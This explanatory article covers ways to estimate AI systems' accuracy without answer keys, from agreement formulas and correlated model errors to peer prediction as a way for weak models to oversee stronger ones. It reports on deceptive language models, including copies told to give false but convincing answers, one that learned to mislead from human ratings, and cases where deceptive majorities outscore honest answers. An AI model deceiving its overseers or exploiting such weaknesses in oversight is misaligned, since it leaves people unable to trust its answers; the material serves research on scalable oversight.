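The three agreement figures give xy = 0.48, xz = 0.32 and yz = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives x² = 0.64, so x is either 0.8 or −0.8. If x is 0.8, then y is 0.6 and z is 0.4, and the accuracies are 90, 80 and 70 per cent. If x is −0.8, the accuracies are 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Both sets fit because systems that reversed all their answers would still agree with each other just as often. The evaluator therefore has to assume that each system does better than chance.

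The result is sensitive to sampling error. With 200 letters, the 62 per cent figure has a margin of about 7 points. If it had been 56 per cent, the first system's calculated accuracy would have been 107 per cent. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out that a solution containing a square root that doesn't simplify shows the mistakes weren't exactly independent on that test, because accuracy on a finite test is a ratio of whole numbers. Few real tests would pass this check, so evaluators should treat the results as estimates.

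The calculation also goes wrong if the systems favour one answer. Suppose all three accept every true statement and 40 per cent of false ones. If half the statements are true, each system is 80 per cent accurate, but they agree so often that the formula gives 86 per cent. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) uses covariance instead, which removes the agreement that comes from a shared tendency to accept statements and gives the correct 80 per cent here. If the test doesn't have equal numbers of true and false statements, the evaluator also needs the share that are true, which *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) shows how to estimate.

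The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979. They designed it for human annotators, but researchers have since applied it to programs, such as the seizure detectors in *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022). *SkillAggregation* (2024), which is about combining language models' judgements, sets out the steps:

1. Guess how often each system accepts true statements and rejects false ones.
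2. From these rates, calculate the probability that each statement is true, given which systems accepted it.
3. Use the probabilities as partial labels to estimate the rates again. Accepting a statement that has a probability of 0.9 counts as 0.9 of a correct acceptance and 0.1 of a mistaken one.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the rates stop changing.

With accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 per cent, a statement that all three systems accept has a 99 per cent chance of being true. If the best system accepts it and the other two reject it, the chance is 49 per cent, so the best system's judgement counts almost as much as the other two combined. The procedure can settle on a poor solution if it starts from a bad guess, so evaluators should try several starting points. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) adds logical constraints between questions, such as that every cat is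 a mammal.

### When systems share their mistakes

These calculations assume that the systems' errors are independent. Suppose a tenth of the letters are on old-fashioned paper that causes all three systems to err, while their accuracy on the other letters is unchanged. Agreement rises to 77, 69 and 66 per cent, and the formula overestimates every system's accuracy.

| System | Real accuracy (%) | Estimated accuracy (%) |
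|---|---|---|
| First | 81 | 90 |
| Second | 72 | 83 |
| Third | 63 | 74 |

The ranking is still correct here because the paper misleads all three systems. It can be wrong when only two systems share mistakes. Suppose two closely related systems are each 70 per cent accurate and agree on 95 per cent of letters, while an unrelated third is 90 per cent accurate. The formula estimates accuracy at 97 per cent for each of the related systems and 67 per cent for the third, so it ranks the most accurate system last.

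Language models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, whereas random choices would have matched 33 per cent of the time. For the 349 models on the other, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

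Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each 80 per cent accurate on four-option questions would agree about 65 per cent of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 75 per cent of the time, their similarity is 0.28. The full measure uses the probabilities models give to every option, not just their top choices. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

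More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91 to 93 per cent accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

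By this formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten less accurate judges, built from five open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. The judges were assessing quality, so the figures may differ for factual questions.

Different models' numerical answers can err in the same direction. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of 15 small models on estimation questions had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme quantities had less influence. Averaging the models' answers would not remove an error they share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. Part of this correlation comes from the events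 being forecast, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

### Voting and disagreement

Shared errors limit how accurate a majority vote can be. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show that in their model, the vote's error rate never falls below a certain level, however many members the committee has. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

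At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The paper cites this as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. But if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

Voting works better when wrong answers differ from one another. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), several models chose among 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Their consensus picked correct solutions more often than any other practical method on every benchmark that still left room for improvement. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that err independently rarely agree on one, whereas models that err on a yes-or-no question all give the same wrong answer.

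Errors are most troublesome when every system gives the same wrong answer, because comparing answers can't reveal them. Four models in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems. Correlations between pairs don't show how common such errors are. Suppose three systems each miss half the questions, and any two of them both miss a quarter of all the questions. That quarter could be the same for every pair, so that all three systems miss it, or there could be no question that all three miss.

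Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate expected from their pairwise correlations. This was only 17 problems, and the answer key may have been wrong for some of them.

Disagreement is more dependable evidence. In the original example, the first two systems disagree about 26 per cent of the letters, and one of them must be wrong about each of these. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least 26 per cent, however their mistakes are related. The real rates, 10 and 20 per cent, add up to 30. No similar calculation gives an upper limit, because both systems could be wrong about every letter on which they agree.

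### Predicting another system's answer

Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps to predict someone else's answer. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005 to encourage people to give honest feedback when nobody could check it. In the version described here, each round has three roles. The source gives the answer to be scored, the target answers the same question, and the expert predicts the target's answer, once with the source's answer and once without it.

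source's score = log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and the source and target are each right 80 per cent of the time, independently. Before seeing the source's answer, the expert puts the probability that the target says "true" at 0.5. If the source says "true", that probability rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. The source then scores log(0.68/0.5), or 0.31, if the target agrees, and log(0.32/0.5), or −0.45, if it doesn't.

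| What the source does | Chance that the target agrees | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its belief | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Answers at random | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| Reports the opposite | 0.32 | −0.21 |

An honest source scores higher here because the expert assumes that the source is honest. If the expert learned that the source always reported the opposite, the expert could reverse the answers, and the source's expected score would return to 0.07.

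The original version of peer prediction requires the organiser to know how one person's answer changes the probability of another's. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, instead asks each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how many people will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

score of an answer = log(actual share / average predicted share)

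The average is a geometric mean. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose 60 per cent of respondents think that Sydney is the capital of Australia and 40 per cent correctly say Canberra. The first group predicts that 80 per cent of people will say Sydney. The second group knows that the mistake is common and predicts 70 per cent. The average predicted share for Canberra is then 24 per cent, well below the actual 40 per cent, so "Canberra" scores 0.53 and "Sydney" scores −0.23. The correct answer gets the higher score, although a majority vote would choose Sydney.

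But the result depends on the minority knowing about the mistake. If they had predicted that only 10 per cent would say Sydney, "Sydney" would have scored 0.54 and "Canberra" 0.09. Prelec designed his method to reward honest opinions, whether or not they are true.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which adapts the serum for training language models, notes that respondents' scores add up to zero when both parts of the score have equal weight. A room of experts and a room of beginners would therefore get the same average. Other methods need neither a known probability model nor predictions from the respondents. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) describes a setting in which everyone answers the same large set of questions, so the organiser can learn from the answers how they are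 related.

### A language model as the expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a language model as the expert. They give it three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers, so that it can learn how the two are related. They then give it a new question with the source's answer and compute the probability it assigns to the target's exact answer. They repeat this without the source's answers and subtract one log probability from the other. Every participant takes a turn as source and target, and the expert can be much weaker than the participants.

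Their first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning that they start with the same probabilities for every combination of answers. Honesty is then an equilibrium, so no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. The proof has three steps:

1. The expert does best by reporting its real probabilities, because its own reward is a logarithmic score, which is proper.
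2. If everyone else is honest, a source that disguises its answer can only make the expert's prediction worse on average.
3. When everyone is honest, a source's expected score is the mutual information between its answer and the target's. Altering answers can't increase this, so no other equilibrium pays more.

The last step allows ties. If every participant swapped "true" and "false", and the expert knew they had, the mutual information would be unchanged. The theorem therefore shows that honesty is one of the best arrangements, but not always the only one. "Honest" here means only that a participant reports what it believes.

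The second theorem allows priors to differ. It assumes that participants and experts draw their priors independently from the same population, and that the priors don't differ too wildly. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, so a lone liar can gain at most a small amount ε. The number of each must be at least

(16(I + L)/ε) × log((I + L)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here I limits how strongly one answer can affect the probability of another, L limits how far priors can disagree, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With I = L = 2, |A| = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 3,100 participants and 3,100 experts. The experiments used at most a handful of each, so the guarantee doesn't cover their results. Models trained on much of the same text are also unlikely to have independent priors.

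### Weak experts and strong participants

The experiments used models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters and 37,079 questions on 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine. Qiu and colleagues used the correct answers only to check the results.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They recovered most of the lost accuracy by training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, computed using an expert model with only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a language model judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

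Another experiment tested whether the scores could identify better models. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 usually scored higher than the 70-billion version, which usually scored higher than the 8-billion version.

The researchers also compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model. They told the deceptive copies to give false but extremely convincing answers, then measured how well each score predicted which copies were honest. Judges did worse than random guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times larger than the judges. Peer prediction detected deception better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

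Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror, the target to a defendant and the source to an informant. The informant's testimony changes little for a capable juror, who can work out most of the case alone. A weak juror relies on it, so honest testimony helps more and false testimony does more harm.

The advantage of weak experts isn't consistent across models. With Qwen 2.5 7B as the participant, the honest copy scored higher than the deceptive one on 80 per cent of questions when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, and on 74 per cent when it had 7 billion. With a 3-billion-parameter expert from the same family, the figure was only 44 per cent, which is below chance.

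Detecting lies also differs from detecting errors. The next table shows how each score correlates with whether an individual answer was correct. The consistency method is a third way of scoring answers that the researchers used for comparison.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.099 | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| 360 million | 0.098 | −0.023 | −0.014 |
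| 0.5 billion | 0.195 | 0.080 | −0.024 |
| 1 billion | 0.046 | 0.054 | 0.120 |
| 3 billion | −0.042 | 0.079 | 0.185 |
| 7 billion | −0.160 | 0.151 | 0.238 |

Peer prediction beat the judge when both were small, but with the largest expert it tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones. The researchers attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label. This explains only part of the problem, because a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of about 0.80 with the label.

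Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing several candidates on questions with known answers. That is sensible given these results, but it means the method still needs a small answer key.

The scores track accuracy better when the researchers average them by subject. The correlation is then 0.50 overall and about 0.80 for mathematics and biology. But it is only 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge, where models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. Some of these figures may rest on few data points, since each subject contributes only one point per model. Peer prediction still seems to work best for reasoning and worst for the factual recall that general knowledge tests measure.

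### Misconceptions and coordinated answers

A shared misconception can score better than the truth. Suppose an expert can't identify the capital of Australia but predicts that the source and target will usually agree. It gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 as the target's answer, which rises to 0.7 if the source answers "Sydney" and falls to 0.3 if the source answers "Canberra". If the target mistakenly answers "Sydney", the source scores 0.34 for the same false answer and −0.51 for the true one.

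Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed source should help to predict the answers of less-informed targets, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. The answer "Canberra" would help in this way only if the expert knew that when some people say "Canberra", others often say "Sydney". A source could supply this information by adding that many people think Australia's capital is Sydney, but a short answer wouldn't include it.

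Peer prediction also seems to do more than reward similarity to the majority. In a test with participants from different model families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, weak experts still did better. The researchers found the same pattern with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human ratings, without instructions to lie.

The method was less reliable when deceptive models made up half or more of the group. With four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or three of the copies were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The theorems cover only one participant changing its answers at a time, so they don't apply to these cases.

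Systems can also coordinate without any intent to deceive. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that some small models become confident in false claims after exchanging views. An evaluator should therefore collect each system's answers separately, which prevents the systems from influencing one another during the test but can't undo what they learned from the same sources.

### Rankings without a scale

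Peer prediction can give an answer credit for being close to what other systems say, but the score doesn't show how close the answer is to the truth. Suppose three systems date a letter to 1890, 1891 and 1950. The first two answers help to predict each other, so they score well, and the third scores badly. If the letter is from 1948, the third answer is only two years off, while the other two are off by more than fifty.

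The score depends on the expert and the targets as well as the source, so a score of 0.3 in one group can't be compared with 0.3 in another. Qiu and colleagues suggest combining many comparisons into Elo ratings, like those used in chess. This would rank more systems together, but even the top system could be wrong about most things. The agreement method does estimate accuracy as a percentage, but shared mistakes can inflate it, and it gives no credit for answers that are nearly right.

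Even a few reliable answers can be more useful than elaborate comparisons. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies tasks such as students grading one another's work, where a teaching assistant can check some of the grades. In the simplest scheme, the assistant checks a random selection, and students are rewarded for agreeing with the assistant on those and get a fixed reward for the rest. This gave stronger incentives for honesty than many peer prediction methods and needed fewer checks. If an archive could date even thirty of the letters by other means, the historian could measure how many years off each system was on those letters, which can't be done by comparing the systems with one another.
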